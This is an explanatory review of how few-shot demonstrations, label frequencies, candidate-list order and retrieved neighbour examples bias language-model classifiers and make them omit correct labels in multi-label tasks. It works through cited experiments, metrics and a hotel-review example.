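# How few-shot examples bias language models toward some labels and make them miss others

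## Few-shot classification, candidate lists and missed labels

Few-shot classification sorts texts into categories using a language model, a program trained on a large body of writing to predict how a text continues. The user writes a prompt containing a few texts with their correct labels, then adds a new text, and the model predicts its label. The model gets no further training, so a handful of examples can replace the thousands that an ordinary classifier needs, which is the method's main attraction.

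The model's answer can also depend on which labels appear in the examples, the order of the examples, and the order in which the prompt lists the permitted labels. Label bias is a preference for some labels that does not come from the text itself. If each text has one correct label, the resulting error is easy to recognise because the answer is wrong. If a text can have several, the model may instead give correct labels but leave others out.

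### From prompt to label

The method became widely known through GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described how GPT-3 used in-context learning, which means performing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. A demonstration is a worked example made up of an input followed by its label or labels. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, only an instruction. GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, which usually left room for 10 to 100 demonstrations.

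Such a model has no separate part for classification. For any prompt, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To get a label out, the experimenter picks a token for each permitted label, ignores the rest of the vocabulary and compares. Suppose the tokens for three labels have raw scores of 3, 1 and 0. Softmax over those three gives about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the first label wins. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) has the general rule in symbols:

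$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} P_\theta(y \mid C, x)$$

Here $x$ is the new text, $C$ the set of demonstrations, $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of permitted labels and $\theta$ the model's weights. Each label's probability is conditioned on both the demonstrations and the text. The rule doesn't limit the demonstrations to explaining the task, so they can change the predicted label even when $x$ stays the same.

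Many labels run to more than one token. The probability of the whole label is then a product, with each token's probability computed after the tokens before it, as in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021):

$$P(y \mid C, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid C, x, y_{<t})$$

Each extra token multiplies a label's probability by a factor below one, so a long label can lose to a short one merely because it is long. Brown and colleagues corrected for this on most tasks by comparing likelihoods per token. On three sets of exam-style questions, they got better results by dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:", which lowers the score of answers that the model finds likely whatever the question. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) scored only the first token of each label, which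 works as long as no two labels begin with the same token.

The other option is to have the model write its answer, then take the label from the text. This requires no access to the scores, but the text doesn't show whether the label won narrowly or by a wide margin.

### One correct label or several

Choosing the label with the highest score suits a single-label task, where each text has exactly one correct label. In a multi-label task, a text may have none, one or several. In one of their prompts, Ma and colleagues list seven emotions and ask the model for none, one or more of them per message. Each demonstration ends with a list of labels in brackets, and the model writes its own list for the new message.

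When a message can have several labels, the model has to predict how many apply as well as which ones. The label probabilities don't show how many, because they add up to one whether the message deserves one label or four. A model that systematically writes too few or too many labels has a count bias.

An invented hotel review will serve as an example: "The room was spotless, but the bar below kept us awake until three, and the hotel charged my card twice." The prompt offers six candidates in this order:

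1. noise
2. food and drink
3. billing
4. booking
5. cleanliness
6. staff

The correct labels are noise, billing and cleanliness, at ranks 1, 3 and 5. The wrong candidates near the top are plausible, because the review mentions a bar and a double charge could easily start with a booking error.

Suppose the model answers only "noise". Precision, the share of its labels that are correct, is 1. Recall, the share of the correct labels that it names, is 1/3. The Jaccard index divides the number of labels that appear in both sets, the predicted and the correct, by the number that appear in either. That comes to 1/3 as well. Exact match requires the two sets to be identical, so it is 0. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with several correct options, uses these measures and averages them over all its questions. Other answers to the same review would score as follows:

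| Model's answer | Precision | Recall | Jaccard index | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noise | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| noise, billing | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| noise, food and drink, billing | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| all six candidates | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| noise, billing, cleanliness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Precision stays perfect even though the model misses two of the three correct labels. A test that checks only whether the model's first label is correct would also give a perfect score. Recall falls when labels are missing, but a model can raise it by naming every label, as the fourth row shows, so precision and recall should be used together. Exact match shows that an answer is wrong but not how wrong, because it gives zero both to an answer that lacks one label and to an answer with no correct labels.

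### What "top-ranked" can mean

Six labels fit easily into a prompt, but real catalogues can be much larger. A retriever, a program that uses less compute than the language model, then picks out labels that resemble the text, and this shortlist is called the candidate list. The method in *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2026) merges a ranking by meaning with a ranking by shared words and passes 15 candidate labels to the language model. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) describes a similar but larger system that LinkedIn uses to decide which skills and licences a member's profile supports. Its retriever ranks thousands of qualifications per member, and a language model judges them in rounds of several hundred.

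In the hotel example, calling noise the top-ranked label could mean that it comes first in the prompt (its list position), that the retriever ranked it as the best match for the review (its retriever rank), or that the language model gives it the highest probability (its model rank).

A label's position in the candidate list, its retriever rank and the language model's preference for it often coincide. Whoever builds the prompt tends to paste in the retriever's list unchanged, so list position follows retriever rank. A good retriever and a good language model will also often favour the same label because both respond to the same words in the text. *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision* (2026), on reordering search results with a language model, separates the retriever's ranking from the model's preference. The model's label probabilities set the new order, and the retriever's ranking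 only breaks ties and places the candidates below the cutoff.

The language model has no access to the retriever's ranking unless the prompt reveals it through the order of the list or printed scores. If the model answers "noise" when noise is listed first, the position may have caused the answer, or the review may have contained stronger evidence for noise than for any other label. To test this, one can move cleanliness to first place and noise to fifth, keep the review and demonstrations the same, and run the model again. If the answer changes to "cleanliness", this suggests that list position affected it. If the answer is still "noise", the likely cause is the review, the demonstrations or a general preference for that word, and separating those requires further changes to the prompt.

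LinkedIn's engineers ran a test of this kind on an older system, which put 20 qualifications into one prompt and had a model with 1.5 billion weights write a list of YES and NO answers. They had trained the model for this job, and the prompt contained no demonstrations. According to *From Generation to Scoring*, shuffling and regrouping a member's qualifications changed 24.8% of decisions when the model had the least training data and 0.86% when it had the most. In a version that scores each qualification separately by comparing only the probabilities of YES and NO, at most 0.01% of decisions changed. Regrouping also changes which qualifications share a prompt, so position alone may not account for all of the 24.8%. The profile and the wording of each qualification stayed fixed, so they can't have caused any of these changes.

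The LinkedIn system can also miss a label that the model never judged. It considers only the retriever's shortlist, and it stops early once the share of accepted qualifications in a round falls below a threshold. A missing label can therefore mean that the model rejected it or never judged it. In the hotel example, all three correct labels are in the prompt, so any omission is the language model's error.

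### Anchoring, and other uses of the word

Anchoring occurs when a model favors a label that the demonstrations or the label's rank have made salient, and misses other correct labels as a result. A model that writes "noise" first and then adds billing and cleanliness is not anchored, because it has missed no correct label. A model that writes exactly one label for every text has a count bias, and would miss two labels in the hotel review whatever the labels' order. To show anchoring, an experimenter has to change what is salient while keeping the text fixed, and find that this changes which correct labels the model misses, or how many.

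The term "anchoring" comes from psychology, where it means the effect of an initial number on a later estimate. Language models show something similar. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions such as next week's share price, with a high or a low hint. The higher hint produced the higher answer in 151 of 162 comparisons. But some hints were last week's actual highs and lows, which a sensible forecaster would also use. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, first asked models whether a manager would allocate more than, say, 87% of a budget, and then asked for the allocation. They tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias, including anchoring, in at least some of the models. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, found mostly positive anchoring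 effects in the output probabilities of six open models, with large differences between models.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used a task closer to classification. They turned 100 numerical questions into multiple choice with nine options and opened each prompt with an irrelevant number from a slot machine. All four models, Qwen and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion weights, shifted toward that number. Models can also favour particular letters and positions, so the researchers averaged the answers over 20 random orderings of the options, a precaution that experiments on ranked labels also need.

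Whether such a shift is a mistake depends on what other information the model has. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, measured anchoring in gpt-oss-120B on an index where 0 means the anchor number had no effect and values near 1 mean the model roughly repeated it. The median was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities, compared with roughly 0.49 for people. Bose points out that the anchor was the only information available about an invented quantity, so relying on it may have been rational. Similarly, favoring a label that is common among the demonstrations can be a reasonable guess when a text is vague, but it is harder to justify when the text clearly supports three labels and the model gives only one.

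Researchers on in-context learning also use "anchor" in a technical sense. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, found that the early layers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, collect information about each demonstration at its label word, and that later layers use this information for the prediction. An anchor in this sense is a route for information, which a model could use without unfairly favouring any label. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), the anchor is the meaning a label already has for the model, which demonstrations with swapped labels must overcome. *Anchored Answers* (2024), on GPT-2's tendency to choose option A in multiple-choice questions, comes closest to the sense used for labels.

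### From demonstrations to omissions

The idea that examples in a prompt make a model miss correct labels combines three claims. The first is that the examples shift the model's preferences among labels. The second is that the order of the candidate list also shifts them. The third is that in a multi-label task, this shift makes the model omit correct labels, because it writes the favoured label and stops before writing the others.

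*What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* reports that GPT-3's results varied considerably with the choice of examples, but that alone does not show that the examples' labels caused the variation. Earlier research reviewed in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) is mixed on how much the labels matter. Giving examples random labels sometimes makes little difference, but models can also learn a new assignment of labels from examples, and can lose accuracy when experimenters pair texts with the wrong labels.

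The LinkedIn experiment supports the claim about candidate lists, but only for one small model that was trained on the task and given no demonstrations. Ma and colleagues offer a first clue about omissions. With ten demonstrations in the prompt, the share of Llama 3 answers that had several labels rose roughly in line with the share of demonstrations that did. This shows that demonstrations affect how many labels a model writes, but it doesn't show whether the particular labels in them determine which correct ones the model misses.

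An experiment testing all three claims together would use texts with several correct labels, vary the demonstrations and the candidate order independently, and record which correct labels the model misses. Few such experiments exist. Most studies test one claim at a time, often on models that differ in size, age and training.

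## How often each label appears in the examples

How often each label appears in a prompt's examples can by itself shift a model's answers. If three of four examples are positive reviews, the model may label too many new reviews positive. Researchers call this majority-label bias. Nearly all experiments on it use texts with one correct label, so they show which label the model favors but provide little evidence about which correct labels it would omit when a text has several.

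### Majority-label bias in GPT-3

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters four labelled sentences from film reviews and asked it to classify others as positive or negative. They varied the order of the four examples and how many were positive, then counted how often the model answered "Positive" on a test set with equal numbers of both labels. The model strongly favoured whichever label was more common in the prompt, except where the order of the examples had a stronger opposite effect. Because the test set was balanced, the extra "Positive" answers were mostly errors.

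A prompt with one example is as unbalanced as possible because it shows only one label. On DBPedia, a set of texts on 14 topics, mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues traced such drops to the model often repeating the example's label.

The bias also appeared when the model had to complete facts, such as where a person was born. With four example answers in the prompt, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of them, when only 24.7% should have.

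### A preference for the word itself

A model can also favour a label before it has seen any examples. Common-token bias is a preference for words that were frequent in the model's pretraining text. Removing the examples from the prompt separates this bias from majority-label bias, because there is then no majority label. Zhao and colleagues did this on DBPedia, where all 14 topics are equally common, and GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 topics, the frequency of a label's name on the web correlated with how often GPT-3 chose it (r = 0.67).

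Word frequency explains less in newer models. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested five models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Two write from left to right, as GPT-3 does, and three are diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several steps. Guo and Yuan kept the film-review examples fixed, with equal numbers of each label, and changed only the label words. With eight examples labelled "kind" or "cruel", Llama-3-8B answered "kind" for 99% of the texts. With "strong" and "weak", it answered "strong" for 59%, much closer to the correct 50%.

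Guo and Yuan use the term "label collapse" for cases where a model gives nearly the same answer whatever the text. They found it in all five models they tested, for some pairs of label words. A model's preference between the two words when the prompt had no examples predicted the direction of the collapse in 33 of 45 cases. How common a word is didn't reliably predict the models' preferences. Where one word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other in a large body of text, the models favored the more common word in only 7 of 14 cases, no better than chance.

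Accuracy alone can hide this failure. A model that always answers "kind" scores 50% on a balanced two-label test, about the same as a model that guesses at random. Counting how often each model gives each label tells them apart.

### Newer and larger models

Some evidence suggests that majority-label bias weakens as models improve. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, repeats the four-example test on film reviews and measures how strongly the predicted label depends on the majority label. The dependence was smaller in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (2023) reports that label imbalance had no significant effect on performance in three models. But performance can stay level while the mix of answers changes, if extra correct answers for one label offset extra errors for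 another.

Large commercial models still showed this bias in 2024. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on medical images. They kept the number of examples constant and raised the share with a positive label, meaning a malignant skin lesion or a collapsed lung. The share of test images that the models labeled positive rose almost linearly with it. The two exceptions were in chest X-ray prompts where every example was positive. Claude's X-ray results are missing because it declined to answer too often.

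When the examples had different rates of disease in different groups of patients, the gap between the models' predictions for light and dark skin reached about 30 percentage points on skin images. On X-rays, the gap between men and women reached about 10 points. The models therefore responded to how often a label appeared with each group of patients, as well as how often it appeared overall. This is sensible if the examples are a fair sample of patients, but harmful if whoever wrote the prompt chose them for other reasons.

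The effect need not be symmetrical. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama-3.1-8B judge whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. Its prompt contained four examples, each with a verdict of Yes or No. The answers under judgment stayed the same, so only the examples could change the verdicts. The table gives the share of 200 answers per dataset that the model accepted:

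| Examples with the verdict Yes | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4 (two different sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Three Yes examples raised acceptance to 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human level, while three No examples did not lower it. On NExT-QA, the Yes-heavy prompt led to 66 wrong acceptances and 7 wrong rejections. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leaned toward Yes, so No examples first had to cancel that lean. Their figures support this only weakly, because with balanced examples the model accepted about as many answers as people did. They also had only one Yes-heavy set of examples, and its mix of question types differed from that of the other sets.

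### Why random labels can cost so little

A well-known experiment seems to contradict all this, suggesting that labels matter too little for their frequency to have much effect. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones and found that performance barely fell. They used 26 datasets, 16 demonstrations per prompt and six language models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3, each with two ways of scoring the labels. Nearly all of the 12 combinations of model and scoring method lost between 0 and 5 percentage points.

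Min and colleagues changed which label went with each text but left the set of labels almost intact. They drew each random label from the task's real labels with equal probability. With two labels and 16 examples, the chance that all 16 labels are the same is 1 in 32,768, and the chance that one label appears 12 or more times is about 8%. A typical prompt therefore still showed both labels several times.

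Two of their other results suggest that the label set and the label frequencies matter. When they replaced the real labels with random English words, performance fell by a further 5 to 16 points for models that score a label given the text, the usual method. The loss was at most 2 points with the reverse method, which scores the text given the label and doesn't require the model to produce a label. When they drew the random labels in proportion to the real frequencies in the data, the loss from random labels shrank, in one model from 5.0 points to 3.5.

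The small average loss may understate how much the labels matter, because several of the models were hardly better than guessing on many classification datasets and so had little accuracy to lose. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, random labels lowered the score by nearly 14 points on a financial news dataset, and making every label wrong lowered it by nearly 10 points across five classification datasets.

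### Identical labels

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested what happens when all the examples in a prompt have the same label, so that the labels don't vary as random ones do. Each prompt contained eight short examples, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog". The four tasks each had two labels: dog or cat, positive or negative, hot or cold, and big or small. The six models had between 0.8 and 8 billion weights, and all were base models, which have not been trained further to follow instructions.

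In the main task, all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", and the model then classified descriptions of dogs. Four of the six models got none right, Qwen3.5-4B got 1% right, and Llama-3.2-3B got 12%. With balanced labels, the six models got between 51% and 86%. Liu ran three of the models on all four tasks, and accuracy with identical labels was below 15% in all 12 combinations.

These figures cover only the dogs, because averaging over both animals would hide the bias. A model that answers "cat" to everything gets every cat right, so its average would be about 50%, the same as guessing. An accuracy of 0% here therefore doesn't mean 0% on a normal test set. To check that the effect wasn't peculiar to the word "cat", Liu reversed the labels and gave Pythia models only dog demonstrations. Accuracy on cats was 0% in three models and 10% in the largest.

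Three of the smallest models recognised only 51% to 56% of the dogs even with balanced labels, so their scores had less room to fall, and their results varied widely between runs. The clearest case is Qwen3-8B, which fell from 86% to zero.

Liu also changed the number of "cat" labels one at a time. As the number rose, accuracy on dogs fell in all six models. In Qwen3-8B, much of the fall came with the eighth "cat" label, when accuracy on dogs dropped from 42% to zero. One dog example among the eight can therefore make a large difference, although in Liu's tests this depended on its position in the prompt. Adding more examples with the same label didn't help. With 16 identical labels, Pythia-1B still got no dogs right, compared with 65% when the labels were balanced.

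### Labels that never appear

Liu argues that models treat the labels in the demonstrations as a complete list of permitted answers. In one test of this, all eight demonstrations had the meaningless label "foo", and the models gave "foo" more than 92% of the probability. When the labels instead varied among "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", these five words together received 42% to 67%, and "dog", which was not a label, received less than 0.2%.

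That last number is weaker evidence than it looks. In a related task with four animals, the correct label also had a probability of at most 0.2% when there were no demonstrations, because almost any word could come next. The same models still picked the right animal at least 80% of the time when only the four names were compared. A tiny probability for "dog" therefore doesn't show that nonsense labels suppressed it. Real labels would have raised the probability and nonsense labels didn't, but the models could still have ranked "dog" above "cat".

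The four-animal task offers a better test, since its labels are real words. The possible answers were dog, cat, bird and fish, and Liu measured the probability of "dog" for descriptions of dogs:

| Labels in the eight demonstrations | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five "dog", three others | 52.3% | 59.6% | 88.1% |
| Balanced over all four | 32.7% | 56.3% | 82.0% |
| Only "cat", "bird" and "fish" | 3.5% | 34.5% | 40.9% |
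| All "cat" | 4.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Leaving "dog" out of a varied set of labels cut its probability by a factor of 1.6 to 9.4 compared with the balanced prompt. In the two Llama and Qwen models, leaving it out had a much larger effect than going from a balanced prompt to one with five "dog" labels. But the examples didn't limit these models to the labels shown. "Dog" still had 34.5% and 40.9% of the probability when it was absent, and the models classified 44% and 46% of the dogs correctly.

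Accuracy on this task was 0% in all three models when all eight labels were the same. It was 45% to 73% with random labels and 78% to 92% with balanced, correct ones. Random labels therefore reduced accuracy far less than identical ones did, though more than in most of the experiments by Min and colleagues.

The row without "dog" may be the most relevant to a multi-label prompt, because even a long set of demonstrations will leave out many labels if the catalogue is large. If the probability of the omitted labels falls in the same way, the model would be more likely to miss them where they are correct. Liu didn't test this. The demonstrations in these experiments were just pairs of a description and a label, whereas a prompt with a candidate list names every permitted label, including those that no example uses, and this difference could matter.

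The models also copied the form of the labels. When the examples were labeled "very positive" or "very negative", the probability that the answer began with "very" rose from almost zero to between 74% and 98%, whichever label was more common. The second word depended on how often each label appeared. After "very", the probability of "positive" was 80% to 86% when all the examples were positive, and 5% to 17% when all were negative.

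The largest model in the main experiments had 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and the tasks were short and artificial. Liu also tested two models trained to follow instructions. With the same bare prompts, both scored 52 to 87 points lower when the example labels were identical than when they were balanced. With a chat template, the format in which such models normally receive messages, the gap shrank to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with identical labels. These experiments are therefore weak grounds for expecting a total collapse in a modern chat assistant.

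### Inverted labels

Eight "cat" labels can make a model call every dog a cat, but *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* found limits to what demonstrations can teach a model about labels. The experiments tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks, using up to eight demonstrations whose labels followed a consistent but wrong rule. For film reviews, for instance, every good review was labeled NEG and every bad one POS.

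Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of the film-review sentences correctly after eight normal examples. If it had learned the inverted rule equally well, it would have given the normal answer only about 7.5% of the time. It did so 47.4% of the time, which is close to chance. The share of normal answers fell gradually, from 86.6% with one inverted example to 76.4% with two and 68.6% with four.

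Other models reacted differently. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell to 37.4%, so it followed the inverted rule more often than not, while Gemma-3-4B stayed at 81.6%. On news articles with four topics, the inversion shifted each label to the next topic. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true topic for 43.9% of these articles and the shifted one for 20.8%, and more than a third of its answers matched neither.

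The paper gives most weight to another number, the "semantic override rate", which was zero in every experiment. This rate counts answers that match both the true label and the inverted label. The two labels always differ, so the rate would have been zero even for a model that had learned the inversion perfectly. The real evidence is the accuracy figures, which show that the models moved toward the inverted rule without cleanly adopting it.

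A simplified model shows how both findings can hold. With two labels, one can split the model's preference into two parts:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{dog} \mid C, x)}{P(\text{cat} \mid C, x)} = s_C(x) + b_C$$

Here $s_C(x)$ is the evidence the model takes from the text $x$ after reading the demonstrations $C$, and $b_C$ is a bias toward one label that is the same for every text. The model answers "dog" if their sum is positive and "cat" if it is negative. Suppose $s_C(x)$ is +2 for a clear description of a dog and −2 for a clear description of a cat. Eight "cat" labels might push $b_C$ to −5. The sums are then −3 and −7, so the model answers "cat" both times, even though $s_C(x)$ still distinguishes the two descriptions.

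When the examples invert the labels, a constant bias toward one label can't produce the right answers, because both labels are still in use. The model would have to reverse the sign of $s_C(x)$, so that a barking animal counts as evidence for "cat". Accuracy near 50% suggests that the examples weakened the link between text and label without reversing it. A small model can therefore be easy to bias toward a label even when it is hard to teach the model a new meaning for that label.

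With one prompt that Zhao and colleagues tested, GPT-3 called too many reviews positive. Requiring a probability of 68% for "Positive", instead of the usual 50%, would have made 94% of its answers correct. The model was still picking up information from the texts, but a constant lean toward "Positive" had hidden it. The sum is only an approximation, though. When Xu and colleagues gave different groups of patients different disease rates, the lean changed with the image, which a single $b_C$ can't describe.

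### Balancing the demonstrations

The direct remedy for majority-label bias is to show each label equally often. *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning* (2024) recommends this because, in its mathematical model, performance on a label drops significantly when that label has far fewer examples than the other label.

In 2025, Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues tested the remedy, which they called Class-few-shot, in *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*. They compared prompts containing one, two or three examples of every label with prompts containing the same total number of randomly drawn examples. Their least balanced dataset consisted of tweets labeled with one of four emotions, and only 8.7% were labeled optimism. If the examples come from a pool with that share, a random draw of four contains no optimistic tweet about 69% of the time. The figure is 48%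 for eight examples and 34% for twelve. Random selection therefore often leaves out a label, the situation in which Liu saw a label lose probability.

Balancing improved the results for optimism in all three models. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

| Model | Random examples | Balanced examples, random order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.568 | 0.618 |
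| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.439 | 0.497 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.619 | 0.628 |

The largest model gained least. Szczęsny and colleagues designed the method especially to raise recall for rare labels, but F1 can also rise because the model makes fewer false guesses. The results are therefore encouraging, but they don't directly measure whether the model misses fewer labels. Every tweet also had exactly one correct label.

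A model can still favor one label when the examples are balanced. All the collapses that Guo and Yuan found, including one in which 99% of answers were "kind", occurred with equal or nearly equal numbers of each label. A model can also get the overall rate right while getting individual answers wrong. With balanced examples, the judge that Ahmad and colleagues tested accepted about as many answers as people did, but often different ones.

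Equal numbers of examples per label are also not always best. Xu and colleagues advise matching the label rates in the prompt to those in the population, overall and within each group of patients. This is sensible if the aim is to estimate how common a disease is. But a prompt with eight tweets can't match the rate of a label that applies to 8.7% of tweets, because a single example is already 12.5% of the prompt. Equal numbers make the model less likely to miss the rare label, but it may then predict that label too often.

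### Balance when texts have several labels

With one label per example, balancing means counting examples. With several, the number of times each label appears is tied to the number of labels per example. Let $f_\ell$ be the share of demonstrations that carry label $\ell$, and $\bar{m}$ the average number of labels per demonstration. For $L$ possible labels,

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} f_\ell = \bar{m}$$

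The hotel reviews have six possible labels. Each of the following sets of six demonstrations gives every label the same frequency:

| Demonstrations | Share carrying each label | Labels per example |
|---|---|---|
| One example for each label alone | 1/6 | 1 |
| Two each of noise + billing, food and drink + staff, booking + cleanliness | 1/3 | 2 |
| Three each of noise + billing + cleanliness, food and drink + booking + staff | 1/2 | 3 |

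In all three sets, every label appears equally often. But the first set has only single-label answers, and the results of Ma and colleagues suggest that the model may copy this pattern. Trying to remove majority-label bias could therefore create a count bias and make the model miss correct labels. In the third set, each label is present as often as it is absent, as in a balanced yes-or-no task. But every example has three labels, which is too many if most real reviews have one or two.

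Which labels appear together can also bias the model. In the second and third sets, noise never appears without billing, so the model could learn to add billing to every complaint about noise. Showing the labels in all their combinations takes many examples, because six labels can form 15 pairs and 20 triples. Real data are also hard to balance because labels tend to occur together. If nearly every review about billing also mentions staff, adding examples of billing makes staff more frequent too.

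One way to avoid this problem is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each candidate label. Each example then has one answer, so the numbers of Yes and No answers are easy to set. They can be equal or match the natural rate. If two of six labels apply to a typical review, the natural rate is one Yes for every two No's, and an equal mix shows Yes more often than it is correct. Ahmad and colleagues saw no harm from an equal mix, but people accepted more than half of the answers in their task, so equal numbers were close to the natural rate.

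## Copying labels from retrieved similar examples

Many few-shot systems retrieve the labelled texts most similar to each new text and use them as demonstrations, instead of using a fixed set. This usually raises accuracy, but the prompt also includes the retrieved texts' labels, and the model may copy one of them regardless of the new text's content. As with label frequency, nearly all the tests of this effect used texts with one correct label.

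### How retrieval fills the prompt

An encoder, a small neural network, first turns every stored text into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The system embeds the new text in the same way and scores its similarity to each stored text. It then puts the $K$ most similar texts into the prompt, each with its label. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* gives the rule, in which $\mathcal{D}$ is the store and $s$ the similarity score:

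$$C = \text{TopK}_{(x_i, y_i) \in \mathcal{D}} \; s(x, x_i)$$

The stored label $y_i$ does not affect $s$, so the retriever selects examples without using their labels. But similar texts often share a label, so the labels in the prompt tend to cluster on a few categories, which differ from one new text to the next.

Suppose a retriever finds five stored reviews that resemble the hotel review with three correct labels:

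| Rank | Similarity | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | noise |
| 2 | 0.79 | billing |
| 3 | 0.75 | noise |
| 4 | 0.70 | staff |
| 5 | 0.69 | billing |

The labels on the retrieved examples form an implicit candidate list. Noise and billing appear twice each, with similarities that add up to 1.57 and 1.48, so noise ranks first, billing second and staff third. Cleanliness is also correct, but it isn't on the list.

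A program can classify from this list without a language model, by a nearest-neighbour vote:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \, \mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$ is 1 if example $i$ has label $y$ and 0 otherwise. If every weight $w_i$ is 1, each example gets one vote. Some versions give closer examples more weight. If a language model does no better than this vote on the same examples, the neighbours' labels may account for most of its accuracy.

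### An identical example with the wrong label

Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) coined the term "copying effect" in *Z-ICL* for a model's tendency to repeat the label of a very similar example. Earlier work had found that random labels reduce accuracy only slightly. *Z-ICL* found that this held for GPT-J on three sets of reviews when the examples were chosen at random, but that random labels reduced accuracy much more when the examples were each review's nearest neighbours.

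With an exact copy of the test review among the examples, GPT-J repeated the copy's label 90.8% of the time when it was right and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. For GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion weights, the figures were 94.2% and 81.7%. The wrong-label results are better evidence of copying, because a model could give the right label by reading the review well. With 16 ordinary examples, GPT-J classified 84.4% of these reviews correctly, so without copying it should have given the wrong label only about 16% of the time.

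Exact duplicates are an extreme case, and both models are old. Lyu and colleagues also used the reverse scoring method, which scores each label by how probable the input text is after it. When a duplicate of the input follows "terrible" in the prompt, the same text becomes more probable after "terrible", so the model may have been repeating the text more than the label.

Lyu and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using similar sentences instead of duplicates. They took the sentences nearest to each test input from a large text collection and gave them random labels. With these examples, GPT-J averaged 58.5% on six datasets, compared with 61.0% without examples. The average rose to 65.8% after two changes that make copying harder: they used the sentences next to the nearest ones and replaced each label with a synonym, such as "good" for "great".

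Models vary in how readily they copy. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on invented words. In one prompt, "zud-or-um" means one big zud, and "-nak" is defined as the ending for "many". The correct word for many big wugs is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the closest example answers "wug-or-um". Six models clearly preferred the copied answer, eight preferred the correct one and three fell in between. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the rule. The results are a reason not to assume that every model copies as GPT-J did, although the task wasn't classification. Training may matter more than size. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports more blind copying after training with similar examples in the context than after training with contrasting ones.

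### Which labels the neighbours bring

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* is an audit of how language models label political texts. It includes counts of the labels that a retriever brought into the prompt for three collections:

| | Party manifestos | US protest reports | Reports of violence in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in use | 49 | 5 | 12 |
| Examples per prompt | 8 | 10 | 20 |
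| Average share with the most common label | 52.5% | 70.0% | 75.9% |
| Average number of different labels | 4.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Prompts that contain the correct label | 84.1% | 94.1% | 97.1% |

The retrieved examples usually include the correct label, but much less often for rare categories. They included it for 66% of manifesto sentences from the rarest third of categories, and for only 12% of the protest reports labeled "demonstration". A model can still give a label that is missing from the examples, but Liu's experiments with animal names suggest that it is less likely to do so.

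Overall scores can hide harm to rare categories. On the protest reports, adding retrieved examples to the written definitions raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1, in which common categories count most, from 0.658 to 0.677. Its macro-F1, in which every category counts equally, fell from 0.437 to 0.430. Llama-3.3-70B scored lower on both measures, but its macro-F1 fell much further, from 0.480 to 0.411. The low coverage of rare categories is a likely cause.

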